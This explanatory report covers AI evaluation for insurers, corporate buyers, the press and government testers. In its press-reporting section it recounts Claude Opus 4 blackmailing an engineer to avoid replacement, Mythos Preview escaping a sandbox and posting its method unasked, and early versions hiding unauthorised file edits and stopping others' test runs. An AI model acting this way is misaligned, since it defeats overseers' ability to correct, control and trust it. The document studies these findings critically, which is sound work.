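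A backstop limited to the leading developers would be easier to run. Trout suggests that they first form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, with premiums based on each member's risk. Members would have good reason to examine one another's dangerous capability tests, because they would all pay for a catastrophe. But they are also competitors, so they would probably want a neutral body to see the results instead. With so few members, the mutual could cover only part of a very large loss, and the government would have to cover the rest.

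Leung and colleagues think a government backstop carries a higher risk of carelessness than the other arrangements they compare. They recommend that those covered pay a share of each loss. The government could also charge developers a fee that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities and falls when outside testers find that its safeguards work. Without such a fee, taxpayers would bear the largest risks, and developers would have even less reason to measure them.

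## Informing companies that buy and deploy models

An insurer can price an AI system's mistakes, but the company that buys the system decides how much damage those mistakes can do. It chooses which model to use for which task, what data and tools the model can reach, how closely people supervise it, and when to switch models or stop.

A company's choices about which model to use, what to use it for and how much staff check its work depend on each other. A company might accept a mediocre model for drafting emails that staff check, but reject a much better one for sending emails that nobody checks. A published score is rarely enough to make these choices, because it comes from a tester's setup, while the company adds its own documents, tools and instructions.

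The model may also change after the purchase. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice from 41 models, found that only five offered a dated snapshot, a version that stays the same. Developers can update some of the others without notice. A buyer could test a model in March and be using a different one in June under the same name.

### How companies use public scores

For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 about how they used benchmarks. Eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but those in products and policy usually wanted more evidence before making an important decision. A low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it chosen. One software developer had seen colleagues make small code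 changes because of a benchmark, but never launch or cancel a product.

An AI engineer in the study explained why scores are hard to use. If every model gets 70–80% on a legal benchmark, a law firm can't tell whether to start using them or wait for 95%. If human lawyers would get 60% on the same questions, the models are already doing very well.

Nineteen interviews can't show how common these habits are, and people may describe their own work too favourably. Newer studies report similar findings, though. *Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews in early 2025 with 19 people who were building products on language models. Several used public leaderboards to shorten their list of candidates, but none ran full benchmark suites on their products. Twelve began with informal "vibe checks", and 17 collected feedback from users. Teams often knew that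 a product had failed but not whether the instructions, the document search or the model had caused the failure, so they didn't know what to fix.

In a survey of 27 AI product companies for *AlphaEval* (2026), 63% had little confidence that model updates improved their products, and about a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 74% of teams relied on human evaluation. Evidence about some agents arrives late; a team that runs one for an insurer, for example, may learn of a mistake only when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval. These studies mostly covered companies that build AI products, so ordinary buyers probably test even less.

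In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people across the City of Amsterdam's organisation and found that even technical staff didn't know what the common benchmarks measured. Staff also said that raw scores would tempt them to pick the top model and ignore others that might do the job equally well.

The city therefore compared more than 30 models itself, on factual accuracy, honesty about gaps in their knowledge, social bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data. No model was best at everything, and the most accurate models weren't always the most honest. Honesty matters because a civil servant can look up an answer the model declines to give, but may pass on a confident mistake to a citizen.

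Even a careful buyer can't get some of the information it wants. The city's advisers put energy use among their two top priorities, but the overview has no energy figures for commercial models such as GPT-5. The staff who use the city's chatbot had different priorities from the advisers. In a survey of 429 of these users, quality and accuracy came first by a large margin, and sustainability and inclusion scored much lower than they had with the advisers.

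### What buyers receive

| Evidence | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards, as its developer tested them | The buyer's data, tools and instructions |
| EU documentation for firms that build on a model | Intended tasks, technical details, licence and training data | Test results, unless the developer adds them |
| AIUC-1 certificate | The controls around one agent and its resistance to attacks | How well the agent does the buyer's work |
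| Artificial Analysis index | Scores and cost per task under standard conditions | The buyer's own tasks, and most work in other languages |
| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | Performance on data that developers can't train on | Most business tasks, so far |

System cards are most useful to a buyer for their descriptions of safeguards and known weaknesses. Scores from two developers' cards may not be comparable, because the developers may have tested differently. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide for testers, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

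In the EU, developers of general-purpose models must inform firms that build those models into their own AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the information to give these firms "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The minimum list in the European Commission's *Annex XII* includes the intended tasks, the acceptable uses, the number of parameters, the licence and the origin of the training data, but not evaluation results. Developers must record those results too, but only have to provide them to authorities that ask. A firm that is about to depend on a model may therefore be unable to find out how it did in its developer's tests, even though a regulator can.

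A firm could argue that nobody can have a good understanding of a model's limitations without seeing test results. This is a reasonable reading, since the annex only sets a minimum, but the developer can answer that some results are trade secrets. Asking for the results before signing the contract would be easier. The duty also exempts open-source models unless they pose systemic risk, and it doesn't cover companies that subscribe to a finished product and build nothing themselves.

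The AIUC-1 certificate covers a whole agent, not just the model inside it. According to Sensiba, an auditing firm provisionally accredited for this work, an auditor reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs, and the agent is then tested with thousands of hostile prompts. But the seller chooses the auditor and decides which agent to certify, so the certificate may not cover the agent the buyer wants. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also warns that documents alone can be enough to pass some of the safety and society controls.

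### Scores and cost per task

Independent indexes make it easier to compare models because one organisation tests them all in the same way. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, its index combines nine evaluations, with knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each given a quarter of the weight. The company warns that the index may not suit every use.

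Two parts of the index are especially relevant to companies. One measures how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't know the right one. The other has models carry out office tasks in simulated business software, and gives no credit for a task if the model does something forbidden while completing it. Each counts for 5% of the total, so a model that cut its rate of false answers by 20 percentage points would gain only one point overall. A buyer who worries about these failures should look up the separate results.

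The index also reports cost per task, which Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* defines as token prices multiplied by the tokens a model uses, averaged over the index's tasks. This is more informative than the price per token, because a model that writes long answers or reasons at length costs more at the same token price. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 61 and cost $2.03 per task, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60 and cost $2.75, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*.

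Cost per task doesn't include what failures cost the buyer. Suppose one model costs $2 per task and fails 2% of the time, while another costs $0.20 and fails 5% of the time. Over 100 tasks, the first costs $180 more and fails three fewer times, so it is the better purchase if each failure costs the buyer more than $60. An index can't provide the buyer's cost per failure or the models' failure rates on the buyer's own work.

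### NIST's blind tests

NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026 to test models on private data that developers can't have used for training (NIST, 2026). Organisations can submit a dataset and a task, and NIST measures how well leading models perform the task. NIST plans to publish the results with measures of uncertainty and eventually to run hundreds of tests.

This could help a hospital or a bank that has unusual data and no testing staff. So far the programme is very small. It started with results from one model on three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and it will accept very few new tests in its first phase. NIST's *FAQs* caution that the results shouldn't be expected to carry over to new data and tasks. Developers also take part voluntarily. Another drawback, for a company that submits its own data, is that its competitors can read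 the results.

### A procedure for the buyer

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle 20,000 refund requests a month. It should first write down the task and the worst failure it can tolerate. A data scientist interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues lists what must not happen, turns each item into a requirement and gives each requirement a test, so a failed test shows which requirement the product missed. The shop might decide that it can afford to lose $4,000 a month on wrong refunds. If a wrong refund costs $200 on average, the shop can tolerate 20 a month, or 1 in 1,000 requests.

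Next, the shop uses public results to shorten the list of models. It can drop those that do badly on similar work, cost too much or aren't available in a fixed version. Although a low score is weak evidence that a model is safe, it is a good reason not to buy the model, since the shop loses little if it wrongly rejects one of many candidates.

The shop then tests the remaining models on its own cases. It should pick past requests at random, agree on the right answers beforehand and keep the cases private. Suppose a model handles 300 of them without a single failure. The highest failure rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the solution of:

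$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

So the true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a perfect score on 300 cases would happen about one time in 20. (A handy approximation for a test with no failures is 3 divided by the number of cases.) With 20,000 requests a month, a 1% failure rate means 200 wrong refunds, ten times what the shop can afford. It needs a much larger test to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000:

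| Failures in the test | Cases needed to rule out a rate above 1% | Cases needed to rule out a rate above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 475 | About 4,750 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 6,300 |

The shop should decide how many cases to run and how many failures to allow before it starts testing. If it keeps adding cases until the model passes, it will approve bad models more often than the calculation implies. If it changes the agent's instructions to fix a failure, it also needs new cases, because the agent may now do well only on the cases that the shop used to improve it.

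Marking 3,000 cases by hand is expensive, but the shop can reduce the harm from each failure. If staff must approve every large refund, and this cuts the cost of the agent's average mistake from $200 to $20, the shop can afford 200 mistakes a month. A 300-case test with no failures is then enough. For many companies, a spending limit or an approval step will be cheaper than a more precise test.

The calculation also holds only if future requests resemble past ones. It does not account for customers who write emails to trick the agent, so the shop should test such attacks separately.

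After choosing a model, the shop turns on its safeguards and tests the whole system, including the document search, the payment software and the staff who approve refunds. These tests can reveal filters that block harmless requests, or staff who approve every refund without reading the request. If the agent gets a case wrong, a tester can paste the correct policy document into the request and run it again. If the agent then succeeds, the document search was probably at fault. This kind of check helps with the problem van der Maden and colleagues found, where teams could see a failure but not its cause.

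Finally, the shop decides when to retest the agent and when to stop using it. It should retest when the developer changes the model or the shop changes the instructions, tools or permissions. If the shop can't keep the model on one version, it should also rerun a small set of cases on a schedule, because the developer may change the model without announcing it. Falling prices are another reason to retest. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk from July 2026, reports that the cost of a given level of ability falls 10- to 100-fold within 6 to 18 months. The shop should also set specific conditions for stopping. For example, it could suspend automatic refunds if losses passed $4,000 in a month, or as soon as the agent showed one customer another customer's address.

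Companies that want a more formal method can use NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an August draft with a four-stage process that helps organisations design tests around their own goals. NIST asked procurement specialists, among others, to comment on it.

### When a dangerous capability matters to a buyer

Most findings about dangerous capabilities don't affect an ordinary purchase. If a model only summarises invoices and can't reach any other system, its skill at hacking or virology makes little difference to the company using it.

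Hacking skill matters much more when an agent has access to company systems, because a more skilled model can do more damage with that access. Someone could hijack the agent through prompt injection, or the agent could break through a security barrier while trying to finish its task. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face without instructions from criminals.

A buyer can often respond to an assessment by keeping the model and changing the agent's access. Suppose that giving an IT support agent administrator rights saves $30,000 a year in staff time, but a serious incident involving those rights would cost $2 million. If limited rights would prevent the incident, the company should grant administrator rights only if the chance of an incident is below 1.5% a year. A test report that raised the company's estimate from 0.5% to 3% would be a good reason to limit the agent's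 rights.

Weak safeguards matter most when strangers can use the product. If a shop builds a public chatbot on a model that readily helps with hacking, customers may get that help from the shop's website. If the model is open-weight, the chatbot adds little danger to the world, because a criminal can download the same model, but the shop could still face complaints or lawsuits. It would also have to run its own filters and monitoring. CAISI's reports on Chinese models also cover resistance to hijacking, which is a separate issue and matters for internal agents too.

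A dangerous capability can also make a model unavailable. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its index on 16 June, Claude Fable 5 ranked first, four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. But nobody could use it, because Anthropic had switched it off a few days earlier in response to the Commerce Department's licence requirement. A company that depends on a model with striking abilities should have a second model ready and run its own test cases on both.

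## Reporting dangerous capability findings to the public and press

A company that buys a model can rerun a test on its own cases before acting on the result. Most other people hear about the test in the news, often just from a headline, and have no practical way to check the result. They can still vote for a candidate who wants stricter rules, campaign against a project, use a product differently, or complain to a company or a politician.

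In November 2026, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests over data centres in the United States, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Poll results on how much AI affected the vote for Congress varied with the question asked. *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. But *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) points out that when a *New York Times*/Siena poll let people name any issue as their most important, fewer than 0.5% chose AI or data centres. A voter who cares about AI but cares more about prices could easily give both answers.

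None of these polls asked about a test result. Mills quotes Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic campaigns, who found that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing" that AI had done. They felt the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control. Dangerous capability findings are very specific, so they probably decided few votes.

### From a system card to a headline

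The system card for Claude Mythos Preview is 244 pages long, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The card for Claude Opus 4 was 120 pages, according to *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), which Axios published the day after the model's release. That left little time to read the whole card. A headline has room for about ten words, which is enough to say what the model did but rarely under what conditions.

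Public accounts of a dangerous capability finding are most likely to omit that the testers invented the scenario or switched off some protection, how many times they tried, and how other models did. One test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview shows why these details matter. The model had to turn crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The testers supplied the crashes, which an earlier Claude model had found, and left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. In 250 trials, Mythos Preview did far better than two earlier models. Nearly all its successes relied on the same two flaws, which the browser's developer had already fixed in the next version.

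"AI can hack Firefox" would be a defensible headline for this finding, but it would also frighten people who were safe from those two flaws because they had installed the latest update.

### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 was the company's first to include a detailed assessment of how a model might misbehave on its own initiative. The software developer Simon Willison quoted its best-known passage on his blog. In that passage, testers gave the model emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair, making this threat in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing the model's values.

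The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* reports that the model could choose only between blackmail and accepting its replacement. When it had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. Fortune (2025) and PC Gamer also covered the test.

| Report | What it kept | What it lost or changed |
|---|---|---|
| BBC | The limited choice and the preference for ethical options | The headline leaves out that this was a test |
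| PC Gamer | The 84% figure | The headline leaves out the scenario, though the article explains that the figure needs context |
| Axios | The fictional emails | The headline describes blackmail as an "ability", and the text gives its frequency as "on multiple occasions" |
| Fortune | The pretend company and the instruction to think long-term | The summary turns one engineer into several |

These articles were fairly accurate, but least accurate in their headlines. The word "ability" is misleading because any model that can write an email can write a threatening one. The test measured what Opus 4 tended to do when it had almost no alternative.

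A reader who sees only "84%" may also take it for the chance that the model will blackmail someone. If one office agent in 100,000 ends up in a position like the one in the test, and 84% of those resort to blackmail, then fewer than one agent in 100,000 does so. The real danger depends mostly on how often such positions arise, which the test did not measure.

The passage also doesn't give the number of runs. If the figure came from 21 runs out of 25, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%. If it came from 840 out of 1,000, the range would be about 82% to 86%. The number of runs matters little to someone deciding whether to worry, but a lot to someone judging whether the next model is better.

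A reader could also have concluded that Claude was unusually dangerous and switched to a competitor. Willison reports in *Agentic Misalignment* that Anthropic later tested 16 models and emphasised that the problem was not unique to Claude. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but people choosing between products needed the comparison.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the email in the park

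The most memorable story about Mythos Preview also came from a test in which the model was partly following instructions. Anthropic describes it under the heading "Leaking information as part of a requested sandbox escape". A simulated user told an early version to try to escape from a secured computer and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The model reached the open internet and sent the message. According to a footnote, the researcher received the email while eating a sandwich in a park.

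The model then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. According to another footnote, it had not fully escaped, because it had not reached its own weights or any of Anthropic's internal systems.

Futurism retold parts of the story, as did Tech Newsday in *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) and the software vendor Vellum in a blog post, *Everything You Need to Know About Claude Mythos*.

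| Detail | System card | Later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The escape | A simulated user told the model to try | Tech Newsday kept the instruction, but wrote that the model reached the internet "without authorisation" |
| The email | The user had asked for it | In Tech Newsday, it is how the researcher "discovered the breach"; in Vellum, the model writes to a park's administration to reserve space for an event |
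| The public posts | Nobody asked for them | All three kept this |
| Concealing forbidden actions | Earlier versions did this, in under 0.001% of interactions | Futurism kept "rare cases" but attributed them to Mythos Preview, without the word "earlier" |

Every account included the unrequested posts, the detail that should worry people most. The accounts were less accurate about the researcher's sandwich lunch, which Vellum's version replaced with a park booking that the model made while planning an event.

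Errors in retelling can make a model look safer as well as more dangerous. Vellum understated another incident, saying that the model made a coding mistake, tried to hide it by rewriting the record of changes, and did not mean to deceive anyone. According to the system card, an early version had exploited a flaw to edit files it had no permission to edit, and then made sure the changes would not appear in the record. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during such episodes and concluded that these versions were aware that their actions were deceptive.

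Other results in the card limit what the escape story proves. In a harder test by outsiders, the model found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. It also failed to get through a simulated network of industrial equipment, and the company network it got through had no active defences.

In the card, Anthropic also admits that it didn't know how risky these early versions were when it first gave them to its staff, and that it later recorded a few dozen significant incidents. This admission deserves more attention than the sandwich story because it is better evidence about the company's controls than one clever escape, and it gives a politician or a journalist something to ask about.

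### Testing chatbots for voters

People can act more easily on findings about a product they already use. Before the November elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's most common search suggestions (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

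If missing the election would bother a voter as much as losing $50, avoiding a 5.9% chance of missing it is worth about $3, so a two-minute check on the election office's website is probably worthwhile. Few findings about hacking or biological weapons offer an ordinary reader a step as quick and useful.

The 13.9% average hides large differences between products. About a third of Claude's answers had such errors, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products gave the same number of answers, the other four had an average error rate of about 7%. The overall average therefore understates the problem for people who use Claude and overstates it for most others. It also hides a difference between languages. Gardner reports that 32% of the voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

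Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its API, the interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API answers with those on the website and found them similar. McQue (2026) reported the dispute in an NPR story, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, which Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises.

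Test results can depend heavily on the interface. A model alone has no information about events after its training data ends, and Anthropic explains that Claude can find newer information only when web search is on. A test without search would therefore turn up more outdated deadlines. Meta made a similar complaint in 2024, calling another election test "meaningless" because it did not match what people normally see, according to Fortune (2024). Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that when the testers repeated a few questions on the consumer products, Meta AI and Google's Gemini gave stock answers that were not very informative but not wrong, unlike the answers through their APIs.

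So the complaint was justified for those two products in 2024. It is weaker for Claude in 2026 if the nonprofit's comparison was sound, but outsiders can't judge how similar the answers were because the comparison was internal. An API is convenient for collecting more than 150,000 answers, but a test meant for voters should still repeat a random sample of its questions on the public website and publish the error rates for both.

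NPR also ran its own test, in which reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five refused at first. When the reporters tried again, claiming to be in a hurry, four gave lists of candidates to at least some of the voters. OpenAI objected that NPR had set out to get that response, and Anthropic said that such requests make up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude.

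That figure reasonably addresses NPR's test, but not the one about deadlines. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) puts conversations about elections or voting in general at 0.51%, roughly fifty times as many.

A third test, on a different task, also found many errors. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri, and Claude listed local politicians as candidates for federal office.

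These error rates don't show whether voters would have done better without chatbots. A British study, AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, found that around one in eight voters had used chatbots for information at the 2024 general election, and found little evidence that chatbots left people less informed. But it looked at knowledge of political issues, and someone who understands the issues can still miss the registration deadline.

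The companies responded to the tests. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, and Anthropic had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its website to handle requests for voting advice better. The tests may not have caused either change, but they gave the companies a specific complaint to answer.

### Leicht's case against alarming findings

OpenAI's complaint about NPR is an example of what Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, calls the "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that looks like either animal. Many findings have the form "the model does X under condition Y". People who already worry about AI notice X and see a new danger, while others notice Y and conclude that the testers made the model do it. Leicht considers both readings too simple, because a more capable model will naturally be able to do more bad things if asked, but people do ask,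 and nobody wants a model that could cause a disaster in response to one bad prompt.

The Mythos Preview card supports both a reassuring and an alarming reading. Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far by a significant margin, but said it also probably posed the greatest risk from misaligned behaviour. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. The explanation makes sense, but someone could accurately quote either claim and leave out the other.

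Leicht's second argument is that people learn to ignore alarming findings that have no consequences. Writing when OpenAI's o1 was new, he thought companies were publishing worrying results and then releasing the models anyway. He argued that the testers should have demanded a halt if the models really were dangerous, and that the dramatic reporting was overblown if the results were only early signs of future danger. Either way, he argued, people will remember that nothing happened, and sceptics will use this against the next warning.

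Alarms that aren't followed by harm could greatly reduce even a perfectly rational reader's trust in the testers. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a group of testers is reliable. Each alarm has a 20% chance of being followed by visible harm if the testers are reliable, and a 1% chance if they aren't. After five alarms and no harm, the probability that they are reliable falls to about 26%. If the testers had explained each time that the finding concerned future models, the lack of harm would not have changed this probability.

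Companies have acted on more findings since Leicht wrote, most obviously when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. But a successful precaution can look like a false alarm, because the harm it prevents never happens. Years earlier, OpenAI had held back GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI's caution was reasonable at the time, since it did not know what it had, but that Mythos Preview posed a specific danger because it could have given attackers new ways into almost any software. Readers who remember only that companies have called models too dangerous to release before will miss this difference.

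The case for publishing is stronger than the case for silence. Without publication, outsiders would not have learned that Anthropic had underestimated models already in internal use. Publication also let other people question the blackmail scenario, and gave Anthropic a reason to run the test on competitors' models. Government assessments can't replace company reports while US officials keep theirs secret. If the press punishes only the companies that publish bad results, the safest strategy for a company is to publish nothing, so when one does publish, reporters should also ask what its competitors have tested.

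Leicht wants testers to end each set of results with a recommendation, anywhere from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", and to specify whether they are concerned about this model or later ones. Testers may be reluctant, because a recommendation requires value judgements as well as measurement, but they could let a separate panel write it. Without a recommendation, the public has to guess how worried the experts are from the tone of the headline.

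### Do alarming findings work as advertising?

Leicht also suspects that developers benefit from frightening results. A model that can hack a bank must be very good at programming, and a model capable of elaborate schemes sounds like a step towards human-level AI. Developers choose what to feature in a system card and which outsiders get access, so they can promote the results that suit them.

Companies do have a publicity motive for reporting dangerous capabilities, particularly when they are about to sell shares, as Anthropic was in October 2026. But a finding that makes good publicity can still be true. UK AISI's own tests confirmed that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at hacking, and keeping it off general sale cost Anthropic revenue. The model's system card also includes incidents that would be bad publicity, such as an early version shutting down other researchers' test runs after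 being warned to be careful.

This kind of advertising may backfire with the wider public. Mills reports that Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, thinks executives' warnings about job losses and other risks have reinforced people's anxiety. In a poll described at the same event, respondents placed AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies among the industries that Democrats should crack down on. The same warnings may give investors and corporate customers a more favorable view of the companies.

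Readers can check whether anyone independent has repeated the result, and whether the company also published tests that its model failed or that made it look bad. These checks are more useful than guessing at motives, which can't settle the question.

### A finding that survives retelling

Testers don't write the headlines, but they can write the sentence that reporters will copy. "Claude Opus 4 blackmails engineers in 84% of runs" invites misunderstanding. "In an invented scenario where its only other option was to accept replacement, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 84% of runs" is longer, but nobody can quote the number without cutting the sentence in half. Before publishing a finding, testers should check that its summary includes:

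- The conditions, in the same sentence as the result: what the testers invented, what they told the model to do, which safeguards were off, and whether they used the public product or an API.
- The number of attempts and successes. "Once in ten tries" is easier to understand than "the model can", and harder to exaggerate.
- A comparison with an older model, a competitor's model, or whatever people would use instead, such as an ordinary web search.
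- The result that would change the conclusion. For the voting test, this could be a much lower error rate on the public websites.
- Something the reader can do, such as updating a browser or checking a deadline with the election office. If only a company or a government can act, the summary should name it and explain what it could do.

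## Dividing a testing budget among several readers

A government testing institute with a small staff may have to serve developers, security agencies, ministers and the public at the same time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the EU, leaves open what testers with few resources should do first. The difficulty is that these readers want quite different things:

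| Reader | Domain | Metric | Setup | Timing | Form of report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Dangers that would change the release | Whether the model could reach the danger level | Strongest elicitation, safeguards off and then on | Before launch | Private, with full logs |
| Security agencies | Hacking | What the model can break into, and at what cost | Strongest elicitation, safeguards off | Within days, before release | Secret technical briefing |
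| Regulators | Risks the law covers | Result against a limit set in advance | Documented, so that others can repeat it | Once the evidence is solid | Full record for a court |
| Ministers and legislators | Dangers they can fund defences against or legislate on | Rate of change | The same for every model | Ahead of budgets and bills | One public page |
| Export officials | Abilities the controls aim to limit | Score against a threshold, and lag in months | Weights without safeguards | Before licences and rule changes | Confidential finding, published method |
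| Insurers | Everyday failures, and attacks on many firms at once | Failure rate, and how often models fail together | As customers use the system | Before renewals | Figures for each type of use |
| Corporate buyers | Their own tasks | Failures per 1,000 tasks, and cost | Their own system, safeguards on | Before purchase and after updates | Comparison of products |
| Public and press | Products people use | Error rate, with a comparison | The public product | While people can still act | One sentence that includes the conditions |

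### Where the requirements clash

A minister who wants to track a trend needs testers to test every model the same way, while a security agency wants them to do whatever gets the best performance from the newest one. The network's guide recommends always scoring answers the same way, but standardising prompts and settings only as far as the purpose of the test requires.

Strong elicitation also leaves fewer tasks for scoring. As a rule of thumb, the guide suggests adjusting prompts on 70–80% of the tasks and keeping 20–30% for the final score. If a model succeeds about half the time, the score's margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 tasks and about 20 with 25. An institute could therefore run every model in a standard setup and reserve strong elicitation for models that set a new record.

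The model needs separate test runs with its safeguards on, because a result without them doesn't show what the public product will do. For dangerous tasks, the institute should start with the safeguards off. If the model can't do the task even then, there is little point in repeating the test with them on. This shortcut doesn't work for topics like election information, where accurate answers may depend on the safeguards.

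Speed and reproducibility are harder to reconcile. An agency that wants to start patching can use a result that took two days and that nobody has repeated, but a regulator can't. The institute could send the agency a preliminary figure and run the test again for the regulator. If the two results differ, the developer's lawyers will ask about the first one, so the institute should record from the start which settings it hasn't checked.

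Choosing between secrecy and publication partly means deciding who gets which details. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. The public would learn a test's purpose, method and uncertainty, while developers would also learn which weaknesses they need to fix. This is better than current practice for chemical and biological tests. Bengio and colleagues report that the level of detail varies for these tests and that some testers withhold their results entirely. Under the proposal, legislators still could not cite the most alarming details in a debate.

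### Collecting data once

Many of these readers can share the same runs if the institute keeps full logs, with every input, output and action, the model version and the settings. From one set of hacking runs without safeguards, testers could extract:

- the kinds of software the model broke into, for a security agency
- the success rate under a fixed token cap, for a minister following the trend
- the cost of a successful attack and the number of networks that fell to the same method, for an insurer
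- the transcripts and settings, for a regulator
- the number of attempts and successes, for a newspaper

Testers can score one long run at several budgets. If a model had 100 million tokens, they can check whether it had already finished the task after 2.5 million. This works only if the model didn't know its budget, because a model that knows its budget might pace itself differently.

UK AISI's first trends report similarly brought together two years of government-led tests in one public overview, according to the UK government.

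Data collected for one reader can't always serve another. An uplift study needs human participants, and a buyer's failure rate has to come from the buyer's own cases. Once a developer has withdrawn a model, testers can't recover details they didn't record, such as the cost of each attempt. Asking every likely reader before a run what to record takes an afternoon and could save weeks of testing.

### Four weeks for two readers

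Even after sharing data, an institute will have to turn down some requests. Suppose it has four weeks of testing to divide between two readers. Reader A is like the developer in the earlier example, for whom the first test was worth 5.4. Reader B is like the legislator, who needs much stronger evidence before acting.

| Week spent on this reader | Added value for A | Added value for B |
|---|---|---|
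| First | 5.4 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 0 |
| Third | 0.5 | 9 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 |

If the institute always assigns the next week where it adds the most value, A gets the first three weeks, for a total of 5.4 + 2 + 0.5 = 7.9, and the fourth adds nothing for either reader. Giving one week to A and three to B would yield 5.4 + 9 = 14.4, while an even split would yield only 7.4. If the institute had just three weeks, it should give them all to B, even though A's first week is worth more than either of B's first two.

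Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, found the same pattern in a related problem, where someone must use a limited number of measurements to find the best of several options. When there are many identical options, it is often better to ignore some than to measure them all equally. The pattern disappears once every option has had enough measurements, because each additional measurement then adds less than the last.

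B's first two weeks of testing are worthless because the evidence moves B's belief too little to change what B does. When someone has a short list of possible actions, each action is best over a range of beliefs, and this evidence leaves B's belief within its current range. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) traces this explanation to a 1984 paper by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz. An undecided reader, whose belief lies on the border between two actions, can benefit from much weaker evidence.

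Whitmeyer also shows that a little information can be valuable if the tester chooses the test that suits the reader best. Such a test may seldom give a positive result but be conclusive when it does. The developer's test was worth nothing to the legislator in the earlier example, who started with a 0.2 probability of danger. Suppose another test detects only 10% of dangerous models but never flags a safe one. It would justify the law 2% of the time, and the law would then save a net 25 (100 units of harm minus its cost of 75), so the test is worth 0.5 to the legislator. If the institute can't spare three weeks for B, it should look for a demonstration of this kind, such as one complete break-in on a realistic network, rather than run a third of the larger study.

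The value of 9 is a guess, but the 14.4 plan remains better than spending everything on A as long as B's three weeks are worth more than 2.5. If it becomes clear after one week on A and two on B that the evidence won't be strong enough, the institute can give the last week to A, for a total of 7.4. That is only 0.5 less than it would have gotten by spending all four weeks on A.

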